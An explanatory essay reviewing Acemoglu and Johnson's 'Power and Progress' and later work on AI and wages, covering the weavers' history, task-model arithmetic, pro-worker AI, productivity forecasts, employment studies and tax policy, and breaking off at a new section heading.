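# "Power and Progress" on artificial intelligence and how to redirect it

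## What the book argues about AI, and the history it relies on

*Power and Progress* (2023) is a book on technology and inequality by Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics with the political scientist James Robinson. Most of its eleven chapters cover history, including medieval farming, the Suez and Panama canals, the British Industrial Revolution, and American mass production. The last four apply that history to computers and artificial intelligence (AI).

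Acemoglu and Johnson argue against what they call the "productivity bandwagon", the belief that better technology raises productivity, and that workers' living standards rise with it. They accept that people today live far better than their ancestors did, and that technology is a large part of the reason, but they deny that higher productivity automatically raises workers' living standards.

Their reasoning starts from the difference between average and marginal productivity. Average productivity is output divided by the number of workers, Y/L. Marginal productivity is what one more worker would add, which is what matters to an employer deciding whether to hire. A fully automated warehouse with one night guard has enormous output per worker but no use for a second guard. In the simplest textbook economy, marginal productivity is a fixed fraction s of average productivity, so wages (s × Y/L)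 keep pace with productivity. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) points out that nothing guarantees this. Automation, the transfer of tasks from people to machines, tends to lower s, which is also the share of income that goes to workers. If s falls faster than Y/L rises, wages drop while the economy grows.

Wages can still rise if the technology also creates new tasks for people, or if neighbouring industries grow enough to hire the people it displaces. Even then, *Power and Progress* argues, workers need bargaining power and a political voice to get their share, so the outcome depends on who chooses which machines to build.

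### Computers, machine intelligence and the classroom

Chapter 8, "Digital Damage", is about wages. In *Reframing AI* (2023), an essay for the British Institute for the Future of Work, Acemoglu writes that the real wages of almost all groups of American workers grew together from the 1940s to the 1970s. From about 1980 the gaps widened, and the real wages of many less educated men fell. In his *Written Testimony* (2023) to a US Senate committee, Acemoglu attributed more than half of the rise in American wage inequality, and perhaps three quarters, to automation. Automation was also rapid in the 1950s and 1960s, so its speed cannot be the whole explanation. He argues that the earlier machinery came with new tasks in design, inspection, quality control and clerical work, while digital technology brought too few of them.

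Acemoglu thinks the focus on automation is more likely due to a bad choice of uses than to computers simply being better at automating than at making new work. His evidence, which is suggestive at best, is that countries with different institutions use similar technology differently and that the productivity gains from computers have been disappointing.

The economics writer Noah Smith disputes the premise. His long, mostly hostile 2024 review, Noahpinion's *Book review*, notes that average hourly pay in the United States, including benefits, kept rising after 1973, only more slowly. Smith also points out that Acemoglu's best-known paper on industrial robots, written with Pascual Restrepo, found that spending on information technology in general had no effect or a positive effect on jobs and wages. The rise in average pay does not rule out losses among less educated men. The finding on information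 technology is a bigger problem for the book, because chapter 8 blames digital technology broadly, and robots are only a small part of it.

Chapter 9, "Artificial Struggle", is about the goals of AI researchers. Acemoglu and Johnson think the field has fixed on machine intelligence, meaning machines that match or outdo people, a goal that dates back to Alan Turing's imitation test. They would replace that goal with machine usefulness, and judge a machine by how far it extends what people can do. A calculator, for example, has no intelligence but is extremely useful. The mathematician Norbert Wiener proposed related ideas in 1949, and Douglas Engelbart, inventor of the computer mouse, built on them.

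Acemoglu and Johnson, in *It's time to rechart the course of technology*, an authorised excerpt from the book, give four routes to usefulness:

- improving workers' performance in their current jobs;
- creating new tasks;
- giving people better information for decisions;
- building platforms that connect people with different skills and needs.

*Power and Progress* uses a school as an example. Better teaching tools help a teacher give the lesson she would have given anyway. Software that detects in real time where each pupil is struggling makes individual instruction possible, which is new work for her. She can also use that information to decide whom to help next and what to repeat. A platform connects her with other teachers and their materials.

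The same software can assist a teacher or automate her work. A program that detects that a pupil is stuck on fractions can alert the teacher, or it can set the next exercise itself. Acemoglu and Johnson make a similar distinction for chatbots in MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's *Frequently Asked Questions about Power and Progress*. They class ChatGPT as automation because it gives a single authoritative-sounding answer, and suggest that a version offering several answers with citations and explanations would support the user's own judgement. Usefulness therefore depends more on the product and the workplace than on the underlying model, which makes it hard to steer from the laboratory.

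Part of the chapter is now out of date. *An AI challenge only humans can solve* (MIT News, 2023) reports that Acemoglu and Johnson thought AI could not perform essential tasks involving social interaction, adaptation, flexibility and communication. AI systems now do a good deal of all four. This weakens the complaint about "so-so automation", which displaces workers but saves little, because that complaint depends on the machines being mediocre. If the machines are good, the savings are real and the dispute is about who gets them.

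### Facial recognition and unrest in China

Chapter 10, "Democracy Breaks", applies the argument to politics, covering both social media and the state's use of digital technology. Acemoglu told the Senate that internet censorship and digital surveillance had become a bulwark of Communist Party rule in China over two decades. The internet did not weaken authoritarian rulers as early enthusiasts expected, partly because governments could spend heavily on controlling it. AI gives those governments better tools for watching and sorting people. Acemoglu adds that Chinese surveillance and censorship tools are spreading abroad.

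Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested part of this claim in *AI-tocracy*. They took 9,267 episodes of unrest in China (protests, demands and threats) from a database of news reports for 2014 to 2020. They searched almost three million government contracts for purchases of facial-recognition AI by the police and other security agencies. They followed 344 prefectures, the administrative level below the province, quarter by quarter.

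When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, a measure of typical variation, its security agencies bought about 0.20 standard deviations more AI in the next quarter. Other differences between prefectures might drive both unrest and AI purchases, so the researchers also estimated the effect using only the unrest that local weather helped set off. This estimate was larger, between 0.35 and 0.38, but it depends on a random step in the algorithm, and the median over 100 runs was 0.24.

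Whether the technology works is harder to establish, because police buy it where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked at weather that usually favours unrest, and found that it had less effect where the police already owned more AI. One standard deviation more AI cut the effect by a quarter, and a similar increase in AI and high-resolution cameras together cut it by half. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no detectable difference, which counts against the idea that well-run districts just have more technology and less unrest. The estimate of a quarter is imprecise, and in two of the four versions of the test it is statistically significant only at the lenient 10 per cent level. The researchers do not claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI.

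They also found that within two years of winning a security contract from a district with recent unrest, a supplier had released about ten more software products, a rise of 49 per cent, and some of these were for commercial customers. This is better evidence for the book's general thesis than much of the evidence in the book, because a buyer with a political aim changed what firms developed. But the police work did not appear to crowd out commercial software, so the study does not support the idea that surveillance displaces better uses.

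### Redirection and the Progressive precedent

In Chapter 11, "Redirecting Technology", Acemoglu and Johnson argue that too much innovation goes into automation and surveillance and too little into new tasks. They do not call for a ban on automation or data collection. They think governments should not design algorithms but can change the incentives of those who do. Their proposals include tax reform, research funding, data ownership and a tax on digital advertising.

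*Power and Progress* models its programme on the Progressive Era, the period of American reform from the 1890s to about 1920. Journalists exposed the conduct of the large industrial trusts, civic groups organised, and Congress passed laws on competition and food safety. The book proposes following the same order by changing the public story about technology, then building organisations able to stand up to large firms, and then legislating. The Progressive Era is a reasonable precedent for curbing corporate power but a weaker one for redirecting technology, because the Progressives mostly targeted how monopolies priced, lobbied and treated the public, and had much less to say about what engineers should invent.

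Smith objects that the book contains no case of a union or government pushing a company towards a different technology for its workers' sake, and so no evidence that the "menu" of technologies exists. When American unions bargained over new machinery in the 1960s, they asked for training to operate it. Acemoglu and Johnson answer with renewable energy, where public policy helped bring costs down. That shows governments can steer invention towards a goal they can name in advance. But Smith doubts that anyone can say before a technology exists whether it will raise or lower labour's share of income, and Acemoglu and Johnson give no good answer to this in the book.

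### The weavers

The historical case begins well before industry. English peasants gained nothing on balance between 1100 and 1300, while the Church and nobility used higher farm output to build cathedrals. The main example is British cotton, which Acemoglu and Johnson describe with full references in their 2024 article.

Cotton has to be spun into yarn before anyone can weave it. In the early 1700s, spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work; by about 1795, with powered machines, it took 300. This automation helped workers because cheaper yarn raised demand for weaving, which was still done by hand. Many former spinners became handloom weavers, and from about 1780 to 1800 weavers lived well, by one account earning 40 shillings for a four-day week.

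Then factory owners mechanised weaving too. A handloom weaver's weekly pay fell from 240 old pence in 1806 to 99 in 1820, while factory workers' pay stayed at roughly 120. After inflation, the weavers had lost more than half their earnings. Average pay across the whole cotton workforce fell from 200 pence to 108, even though cotton was the boom industry of the age. This time the weavers had no neighbouring trade to move into, because spinning already ran on machines and the factories were not yet hiring on a large scale. Many weavers also hated the discipline of the mills, which the historian E. P. Thompson put at the centre of his account. The law barred workers from bargaining collectively, and fewer than one man in ten could vote. The economist David Ricardo told Parliament in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour, but he reversed himself in print two years later.

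Spinning and weaving make a good comparison because they were mechanised in the same industry and country, a few decades apart, with opposite results for the displaced workers. The power loom's role in the handloom weavers' decline is less clear. Britain had 2,400 power looms in 1813 and 14,150 in 1820, when some 240,000 people still wove by hand, or about seventeen weavers for each machine. Piece rates for muslin at Bolton were already falling after 1800, when almost all weaving was still done by hand, and the number of handloom weavers rose by more than 50,000 between 1806 and 1820. Weaving was easy to learn and cheap to enter, so crowding probably accounts for part of the early fall in pay. The power loom may better explain why pay never recovered than why it first fell. MIT Stone Center's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* (2026), a summary from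 Acemoglu and Johnson's own research centre, attributes the collapse to the power loom without that qualification.

The evidence is even less clear for British workers as a whole. Estimates of real wage growth between 1770 and 1833 range from 8 to 40 per cent, depending on the wage and price series, though most historians agree that little of it came before the 1810s. Smith cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who put real wage growth from 1770 to 1820 at about 12 per cent and growth in output per worker at about 16 per cent. By those figures, wages grew slowly mainly because productivity did. The book's claim is well supported for cotton but doubtful for the national economy.

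Acemoglu and Johnson date the turn to about 1850. Railways, heavy industry and American methods of manufacturing with standardised parts brought new kinds of work, while Parliament legalised trade unions and widened the vote. They tell a similar story about the United States, where Henry Ford's electrified factories created technical jobs, the car workers' union won its 1937 strike, and three decades of shared growth followed the Second World War. New tasks and worker power arrived together in these cases, so it is impossible to say how much each contributed. Smith adds that the sorting of technologies into good or bad for workers looks circular. The telegraph created work for operators and took it from couriers, but Acemoglu and Johnson count it as good for workers, apparently because wages rose at the time.

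### Mills in Asia, and the step from looms to AI

Smith's best counter-example is modern China and Bangladesh, which industrialised with descendants of the same textile machines. Chinese wages soared while the country was making much of the world's clothing, and incomes in Bangladesh have tripled since 1990. When readers raised the rise of Asian manufacturing, Acemoglu and Johnson replied, on the site of the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, that what really matters is who has power in a society. This is a poor answer for China, whose garment workers had neither independent unions nor a free vote. Their own theory offers a better one. The Asian mills drew people off farms into factory jobs that were new to them, and the world market was large enough for the mills to keep hiring, whereas Lancashire's power looms took over a trade that already employed hundreds of thousands. If that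 is right, a machine's effect depends heavily on what workers were doing before it came, and power matters less than the book's title suggests.

The reply also illustrates Smith's complaint about how the book defines power. It defines power as the ability to achieve one's objectives, so if two people want the same loaf, power determines who gets it. Under that definition, power explains every outcome, and persuasive writing falls into the same category as slavery. The objection is fair, but it doesn't undermine the narrower claims, such as those about whether weavers could legally form unions or vote, which can be checked against the historical record.

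Smith also objects that the book has a bibliographic essay instead of notes, so readers often cannot trace a claim to its source. He could find no source for the book's claim of mounting evidence that AI may impoverish billions in the developing world. The 2024 article supplies sources for the weavers, but not for that claim. Smith also misses the book's point when he defends the Panama Canal by citing Panama's present prosperity, because the failure the book describes is the earlier French attempt under Ferdinand de Lesseps, which killed 22,000 people.

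The weavers' experience is enough to refute the claim that higher productivity *always* benefits the workers it affects, at least within a working lifetime. But it can't tell us the odds for AI, because Acemoglu and Johnson chose their cases to make an argument, and a few chosen episodes don't show how often new technology has helped or hurt workers. AI could also be worse for workers than the loom was. Spinners could move into weaving because no machine could yet weave well, but a technology that spreads across many occupations at once may automate the jobs displaced workers would turn to before they can move into them.

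Smith draws the opposite lesson from recent experience. American wages rose, wage inequality stayed flat and employment was high during the decade when modern AI took off. But he was writing little more than a year after the release of ChatGPT, and Lancashire's weavers were also doing well in 1800, before their wages fell.

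## Does AI automate too much? Models, experiments and workplace data

Acemoglu and Restrepo built a model of when automation lowers wages, as it did for the weavers, and when it raises them. In the model, wages depend on how much cheaper machines are than the people they replace, and on how much new work appears for people.

### The task model

In this model, production requires a set of tasks, and firms assign each one to a worker or a machine, whichever is cheaper. Automation shrinks labour's share of the tasks, which pushes wages down, but it also cuts costs and so raises output, which pushes wages up. New tasks for people raise labour's share again.

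Suppose that people do 60 per cent of the tasks, and that the number of workers and the stock of machines are fixed. In the simplest version, which economists call Cobb-Douglas, every task takes a constant fraction of total spending, so labour's share of income equals its share of tasks. Machines now take over 3 per cent of all tasks, and labour's share drops from 0.60 to 0.57. Wages are still s × Y/L, so the proportional change in wages is roughly

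0.03 × ln(labour cost / machine cost) + ln(0.57 / 0.60)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The first term is the rise in output from cheaper production. The second is the loss from labour's smaller share, about −0.051.

If a task costs 100 with human labour and 98 with a machine, the first term is only 0.0006 and wages fall by about 5 per cent. If the machine costs 10, the first term is 0.069 and wages rise by about 2 per cent. Wages stay the same if the machine costs about 18, so in this example automation has to cut the cost of a task by more than four-fifths for wages to rise. If new tasks then bring labour's share back to 60 per cent, the second term disappears and wages rise in step with output.

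Much of this depends on the assumption that the stock of machines is fixed. Automation raises the return on owning machines, which attracts investment. If firms keep buying until machines cost what they did before, all the savings go to wages. Wages then end up 0.1 per cent higher with the machine that costs 98, and 13 per cent higher with the one that costs 10. Even weak automation therefore lowers the average wage only until investment catches up. But the example has only one kind of worker, and people whose trade has disappeared can remain worse off after the average wage recovers.

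Acemoglu and Johnson expect AI to bring mostly so-so automation. They reason that software that merely replaces people will save little, because people are already good at most of what they do after centuries of accumulated skill. Their examples include self-checkout kiosks that work badly. The economist Joshua Gans replied in *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?* that reorganising a business around AI is hard, so firms will do it only where the gain is large. He cited programmers, whose productivity had risen by as much as half with an AI coding assistant.

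### Pro-worker AI and the five types of technology

Acemoglu and Johnson have since moved from "machine usefulness" to "pro-worker", a term tied more closely to the labour market. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) defines pro-worker technologies as those that make human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. It sorts technologies into five types.

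| Type | Example | Value of human expertise | Labour share | Pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | Electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Up or down | Little change | Ambiguous |
| Capital-augmenting | Lighter, faster cable stripper | Up or down | Little change | Ambiguous |
| Automation | Robot that installs cable | Down | Down | No |
| Expertise-levelling | Device that lets a technician read blood oxygen | Up for entrants, possibly down for incumbents | Up or down | Ambiguous |
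| New task-creating | Fibre optics and computer networks, which need specialist installers | Up | Up | Yes |

The verdicts follow from the idea that workers earn a premium for expertise only while it is needed and scarce. American air traffic controllers earn about $145,000 and school crossing guards about $40,000, largely because almost any able-bodied adult can learn the guard's job in three days. A faster tool may not help workers. If it lets electricians wire more buildings and the price of wiring falls far enough, each electrician earns less.

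Ride-hailing apps are an example of levelling because they removed the need for drivers to know the streets. The number of American taxi drivers and chauffeurs rose by around 60 per cent between 2000 and 2018, while their earnings fell relative to the average. New tasks avoid this problem because nobody is doing them yet. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine an AI tool that trains aircraft mechanics to service spacecraft, a trade with almost no existing workers to undercut, but they acknowledge that such tools may be rare.

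More than six in ten American workers in 2018 had occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940, so new tasks have clearly mattered. But they have not always reached the people who needed them. After 1980, much of the new work was professional, technical or managerial, while automation was displacing clerks and factory workers. New tasks are therefore "unambiguously pro-worker" at best for labour as a whole.

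Gans objects that the definition conflicts with itself. Expanding workers' capabilities makes expertise more common, but expertise normally has to be scarce to be valuable. Universal schooling removed the premium that literate people once earned, yet few people would call it bad for workers. Acemoglu and colleagues could answer that they class levelling as ambiguous, not harmful, and that new tasks can increase demand for a skill along with its supply. The definition would then be consistent, but very few technologies would clearly meet it. Gans notes that even their own example, a classroom assistant, might make teachers more effective or might let less skilled people teach.

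### Why markets might choose badly

Gans also thinks a case for government action should start from something the market fails to price, such as pollution from fossil fuels. He finds no clear equivalent for AI, but Acemoglu and colleagues offer one in their argument about rents, meaning pay above what a worker could earn elsewhere.

Suppose a worker earns 120 at one firm and could earn 100 at another, and a machine can do the job for 110. If the firm automates, it gains 10 and the worker loses 20. The economy is 10 worse off, because the machine costs 110 and frees a worker whose labour is worth 100 elsewhere. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence from Acemoglu and Restrepo that firms aim automation at high-rent tasks, where workers earn more than they could elsewhere.

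This is an ordinary market failure, because the firm pays a wage higher than the true cost of the labour. It also weakens Gans's point about adoption, because a firm can save a lot even when the economy as a whole loses. But the argument doesn't answer his complaint about the definition or show how common such cases are with AI. It also supports slowing the automation of well-paid jobs more directly than it supports promoting AI that creates new tasks.

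Path dependence is a weaker reason to expect too much automation. The leading AI firms already know how to build and sell automation software, and alternatives may need years of investment. Start-ups may profit most by building on the leading firms' platforms and selling technology to those firms. Acemoglu and colleagues concede that the market might correct this in the longer run if pro-worker tools prove profitable.

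They also blame the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically valuable work. Researchers who treat AGI as the highest goal will put less effort into tools for workers, and firms that expect AGI soon will see little reason to buy such tools. But these choices are mistakes only if AGI is far off.

Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that "no authoritative estimates exist" of how far AI investment tilts towards automation, and that their evidence is anecdotal. Yet they write in their abstract that market failures "lead to systematic underinvestment" in pro-worker AI. In the National Bureau of Economic Research version, they write that the failures "may lead to underinvestment", which fits the evidence better.

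### A productivity forecast made from 2023 evidence

The criticism that AI is so-so automation holds only if its cost savings are small, and Acemoglu has quantified them. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu 2025, first circulated in 2024) estimates how much AI will add over ten years to total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital. It uses a version of Hulten's theorem, in which the gain equals the share of tasks affected multiplied by the average cost saving. The first term of the wage formula has the same form.

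Acemoglu took 19.9 per cent as the share of tasks exposed to AI, weighted by pay. He assumed firms would find 23 per cent of these worth automating within the decade, which leaves 4.6 per cent of all tasks. Early experiments suggested a saving of 27 per cent on labour costs, or about 14.4 per cent of total costs. Multiplying 0.199 × 0.23 × 0.144 gives 0.0066, a gain of 0.66 per cent over the whole decade. He then lowered the figure to 0.53 per cent because the experiments had covered fairly easy tasks. The corresponding figures in an earlier draft were 0.71 and 0.55 per cent.

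Acemoglu's arithmetic is sound, but his inputs reflect the chatbots of 2023. If 40 per cent of tasks were exposed, half of those were worth automating and the savings were twice as large, the same method would give almost 6 per cent. *AI Economics* (2026), a blog, compares his inputs with those of the AI company Anthropic, which did not estimate how many tasks would be profitable to automate, on the grounds that people already using AI must find it worthwhile. In January 2026 Anthropic estimated a gain of 1.8 percentage points a year in labour productivity growth, or 0.7 to 1.2 after allowing for failed tasks and bottlenecks. Anthropic sells AI, and labour productivity is slightly different from the quantity Acemoglu measured, but neither fact explains a gap of more than ten to one between the estimates.

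Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, reported in June that Acemoglu still expected about 0.55 per cent. Acemoglu told Lichtenberg that very large gains would require "something close to AGI", which he doubted was near, and argued that current models cannot read the mood of a room or make non-obvious connections across fields.

The models are improving quickly, though unevenly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that the company's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) completed 46 per cent of the two-to-four-hour research tasks staff gave them in October, up from 23 per cent in March. For code that serves models to users, the figure was 25 per cent. These agents are not yet AGI, but a ten-year forecast should not assume that they will stay at their current level.

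By October Acemoglu had changed his emphasis. In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans 2026), he grants that the models have "impressive capabilities" but suspects that the laboratories are producing "distorted intelligence", brittle systems that malfunction more as people demand more of them. Gans replies that a system can be both superintelligent and distorted. For wages, reliability matters and the label "distorted" hardly does, because an employer compares what a machine costs, errors included, with what a person costs. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that automation must be nearly flawless to be useful, whereas an assistant need not be. This advantage of assistants shrinks as error rates fall.

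National statistics are not yet enough to settle the forecast. Acemoglu's estimate comes to less than a tenth of a percentage point a year, which is too small to detect. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...* (2026), put output per hour in the third quarter of 2026 at 2.1 per cent above its level a year before, close to the post-war average. If AI were already adding 1.8 points, everything else would be adding only 0.3, so Anthropic's higher figure looks too big for now, though its lower range is possible.

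The labour share looks more like what Acemoglu and Johnson feared. Employees' pay and benefits were 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income in the same quarter, and International Business Times reported in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...* (2026) that 2026 was on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. The task model predicts a fall when automation outpaces the creation of new tasks, but that doesn't show that AI caused this one. Labour's share of value added in American manufacturing had already dropped from 74 to 46 per cent between 1981 and 2016, and an investment boom can raise profits faster than pay.

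### The Economist and the birth-rate paper

In August 2026, The Economist published an article criticising Acemoglu, partly for the forecast. The headline called him "oddly unconvincing", according to Jacobin's *For The Economist, Mentioning Workers’ Interests Is Heresy* (2026), a left-wing defence of Acemoglu that still finds his proposals too vague. The magazine also quoted an anonymous economist who accused him of using his models to promote populist policies that had already failed. Hürriyet Daily News' *Nobel laureate Acemoğlu calls The Economist critique ‘hit piece’* reports that Acemoglu said the article "feels like a hit piece" and that he had asked to respond. He conceded that his forecast had missed "agentic AI". This is a large concession, because agents can raise all three numbers he multiplied to get the forecast.

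Smith, whom The Economist quoted, also questioned whether Acemoglu's findings on automation and wages are consistent. In a 2026 paper, Acemoglu, Autor, Keelan Beirne and Andrew Scott found that places with lower birth rates later had faster growth in output per working-age adult and, within the United States, faster wage growth. They think that a shortage of young workers led firms to adopt labour-saving technology. Smith points out that this explanation works only if automation raises wages, whereas Acemoglu's work with Restrepo found that robots lowered them. Acemoglu has also warned that AI may push wages down without doing much for productivity, in which case it could not make up for an ageing workforce.

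Both findings can be true in the task model. Where workers are scarce, wages are high, so a machine of a given price saves more, and it may fill a vacancy instead of displacing anyone. But then Acemoglu cannot treat automation in general as bad for wages. He has to show that AI in particular saves too little, and for that he relies on the forecast whose inputs are out of date.

Smith doubts the birth-rate result as well. The comparison across countries loses statistical significance after controls for education, urbanisation and other factors. The American result may partly reflect talented people moving to cities like Boston and San Francisco after 1970. If he is right, the paper is also weak evidence against the research on robots.

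### Trials, payrolls and registers

Experiments give more direct evidence of AI's effects at work, though mostly on productivity. *Generative AI at Work* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose employer introduced, in stages, an AI assistant that suggested replies during live chats. A comparison of agents who had the assistant with those still waiting showed that it raised problems resolved per hour by 15 per cent. Less experienced and less skilled agents gained most, while the best became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell a little. The assistant was trained on past conversations and seems to have spread the best agents' methods to novices, which makes it an expertise-levelling technology.

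We cannot infer from this result what happens to pay. If agents become 15 per cent more productive, an employer can serve the same customers with 13 per cent fewer of them. But if lower costs bring in enough extra business, the employer will hire more. A staggered rollout cannot show which will happen, because it compares workers with and without the assistant inside one firm, where both groups face much the same competitors, prices and job market. Once every firm has the assistant, experienced agents may also lose the extra pay they earned for knowing what the software now suggests.

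Results were better on a Chinese delivery platform, where couriers often have to phone customers to get into a building. Couriers with impaired hearing completed fewer orders and received more bad reviews than colleagues with similar experience. In 2024 the platform added a tool that converts between speech and text during calls. Acemoglu and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Chen and others, which found that the tool closed the gap in reviews and that the hearing-impaired couriers then outperformed the rest, in line with their longer hours and experience on the platform.

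The tool clearly helps the couriers who use it. But other couriers were already making those calls, so it looks like levelling under the five-part scheme. Acemoglu and colleagues still count it as pro-worker, and Gans's complaint about the definition applies here too. A useful test of a tool for workers may be whether it removes an obstacle to using skills they already have, whatever its category.

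Studies of jobs and pay disagree. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records up to July 2025 from ADP, the largest American payroll company. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to the least exposed, after allowing for shocks to individual firms. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. Pay changed much less than employment. The job losses were concentrated where people used AI to automate work rather than assist with it, as Acemoglu and Johnson would expect. The result is less certain because technology firms were also cutting back at the time, after a pandemic hiring spree.

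Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that chatbots had no detectable effect on earnings or hours in Denmark. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations and linked the answers to official records. Their estimates ruled out average changes of more than 1 per cent. Users saved about 3 per cent of their working time, but only a small part of that gain reached their pay. Chatbots did create new tasks for about 8 per cent of workers. Some teachers, for example, now had to check whether pupils had used a chatbot for their homework, which counts as a new task even though few teachers would consider it progress.

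The two studies conflict less than they appear to. An employer who stops recruiting juniors can leave the pay and hours of existing staff unchanged, and a loss among the youngest workers may not show up in an average across all ages. Denmark's labour-market institutions also differ from America's, and the Danish data stop in 2024. Even the American data end before AI agents could often finish a day's software work unaided, so both studies mostly measure the effects of chatbots that still needed a person to do the job.

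## Remedies at work: taxes, subsidies, worker voice and training

Acemoglu and Johnson have published three versions of their programme for work. The first is in the last chapter of the 2023 book. That September, *Can we Have Pro-Worker AI?* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2023) listed five federal policies. In February 2026, Acemoglu and colleagues expanded the list to nine policy directions. A dash in the table means no separate proposal.

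| | Book (2023) | Memo (September 2023) | Paper (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes | Reform to favour employment; wealth taxes | Equal rates on labour and on equipment or software | Equal rates |
| Research and purchasing | Subsidies for worker-friendly technology | Research funding; expert advice on what public schools and health programmes should adopt | Focus on health care and education; grants; prize competitions |
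| Expertise in government | – | Central AI unit | Central AI unit |
| Worker voice | Unions and civic organisations | Safety rules to limit surveillance | A say for workers, with safety rules as one example |
| Workers' expertise | Data ownership | – | Legal protection when firms train AI on it |
| Licensing | – | – | Looser rules |
| Training and income | Training programmes; stronger safety net | – | – |
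| Platforms and competition | Break-ups; digital advertising tax | – | Antitrust enforcement |

Protecting expertise and loosening licensing are new in 2026. Training, wealth taxes and the safety net appear in the book but not in the later proposals. The later wording is also softer. Limits on surveillance were one of the memo's five headline policies, but the 2026 paper says only that they "may" be needed.

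### Taxing labour and software

The tax proposal has the most research behind it. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) estimated the overall US tax rates on labour and investment. Their rate for labour was 25.5 per cent, or 33.5 per cent counting the public support people lose when they find work. Both figures include the 15.3 per cent payroll tax, an income tax of about 10 per cent for most earners, and an allowance for benefits such as health insurance, which workers value at only about 65 cents for each dollar spent. The estimated rate on equipment and software was about 20 per cent in 2000, 10 per cent in the 2010s and 5 per cent after the 2017 tax law.

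About half of that fall came from rules that let firms deduct the price of a machine sooner. Suppose a firm that pays 21 per cent tax on profits deducts the full price of a $100 machine at once. It saves $21 in tax, so the government in effect pays 21 per cent of the price and later takes 21 per cent of what the machine earns. The profits tax therefore no longer discourages the purchase. If the firm also borrows the money and deducts the interest, the effective tax rate can fall below zero.

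The full deduction in the 2017 law began to shrink in 2023. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of July 2025 then moved tax policy in the opposite direction from the one Acemoglu and Johnson want. It permanently restored the full deduction for most equipment and purchased software, and let firms immediately deduct the cost of developing software in the United States. It gave workers temporary income-tax deductions for tips and overtime but left the payroll tax unchanged. By the 2020 study's method, the tax rate on equipment and software should therefore be back near 5 per cent, about 20 percentage points below the rate on labour.

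Acemoglu gave the Senate similar figures in 2023, with tax rates of 25–30 per cent on labour and about 5 per cent on equipment. The rates are easy to misread because the labour tax applies to all of a worker's pay, while the capital tax applies only to the return on a machine after depreciation.

Take a firm choosing between a worker and software that costs $200,000. The software loses a quarter of its value each year, or $50,000, and investors want 4 per cent after tax, or $8,000. The worker will take the job if it is worth $44,700 to her after tax. The yearly cost to the firm is then:

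| Tax rates | Software | Worker |
|---|---|---|
| No taxes | $58,000 | $44,700 |
| Software 5%, labour 25.5% | $58,400 | $60,000 |
| Both 25.5% | $60,700 | $60,000 |
| Software 26.65%, labour 18.22% | $60,900 | $54,700 |

At the current rates the firm buys the software, although the worker would be far cheaper without taxes. Equal rates make the worker cheaper, but only slightly, because raising the software rate from 5 to 25.5 per cent adds only 4 per cent to the software's yearly cost. Lowering the tax on labour has a much larger effect. If the software cost half as much, the firm would buy it in every row of the table. Tax reform can therefore save jobs only where software is slightly cheaper than the worker.

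The last row uses the rates that Acemoglu and colleagues calculated as best in the tax study. The memo asks for equal rates, which they did not simulate. In their model, moving from the tax system of the 2010s to the best one raises employment by 4.02 per cent and labour's share of income by 0.78 percentage points, with no loss of revenue. The welfare gain is worth only 0.38 per cent of consumption. The best rate is lower on labour than on capital because the labour market already keeps employment too low, so taxing jobs does extra damage. The result also depends on people not saving much less when taxes on capital rise. Many economic models assume that they would, which makes heavy taxes on capital look much worse.

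The study also found that if taxes on labour cannot fall, it would be better to tax only the machines that take over further tasks than to raise taxes on all machines. Better machines for work that is already automated help workers by making the rest of production cheaper. In the model, an automation tax of about 10 per cent raises employment by 1.14 per cent. In practice, a tax office would have to decide which machines to tax, and neither the memo nor the 2026 paper proposes such a tax.

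The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF 2020), a Washington think tank, rejected an earlier MIT version of the argument. It disputed the comparison of tax rates and warned that higher taxes on machinery would significantly slow wage growth. Some of the evidence fits neither side well. The tax study cites work by Garrett, Ohrn and Suárez Serrato that compares American counties by how much they gained from faster tax deductions for equipment. In the counties that gained more, investment rose by 3.3 per cent and employment by 2 per cent, while wages did not change. So the tax breaks did not destroy local jobs, which they might have done if they mainly paid for automation, but they did not raise pay either. Some of the jobs may have come from other counties.

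Tax Foundation, another think tank, objects that the argument leaves out the other useful work cashiers could do once self-checkout machines free them. The model does allow displaced workers to take other tasks. The loss arises because too few people are working to begin with.

The study also applies poorly to most firms, which use AI by subscription. They deduct the monthly fee just as they deduct wages, so faster write-offs help them only if the owners of data centres pass the savings on. For these firms, the heavy tax on labour matters more than the light tax on equipment. Acemoglu told the Senate that the government could close the gap by cutting or abolishing payroll taxes, trimming deductions for capital or raising corporate tax. Cutting payroll taxes looks the most useful of these for AI, but they fund Social Security and Medicare, so the government would have to replace the lost revenue.

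### The energy precedent and public purchasing

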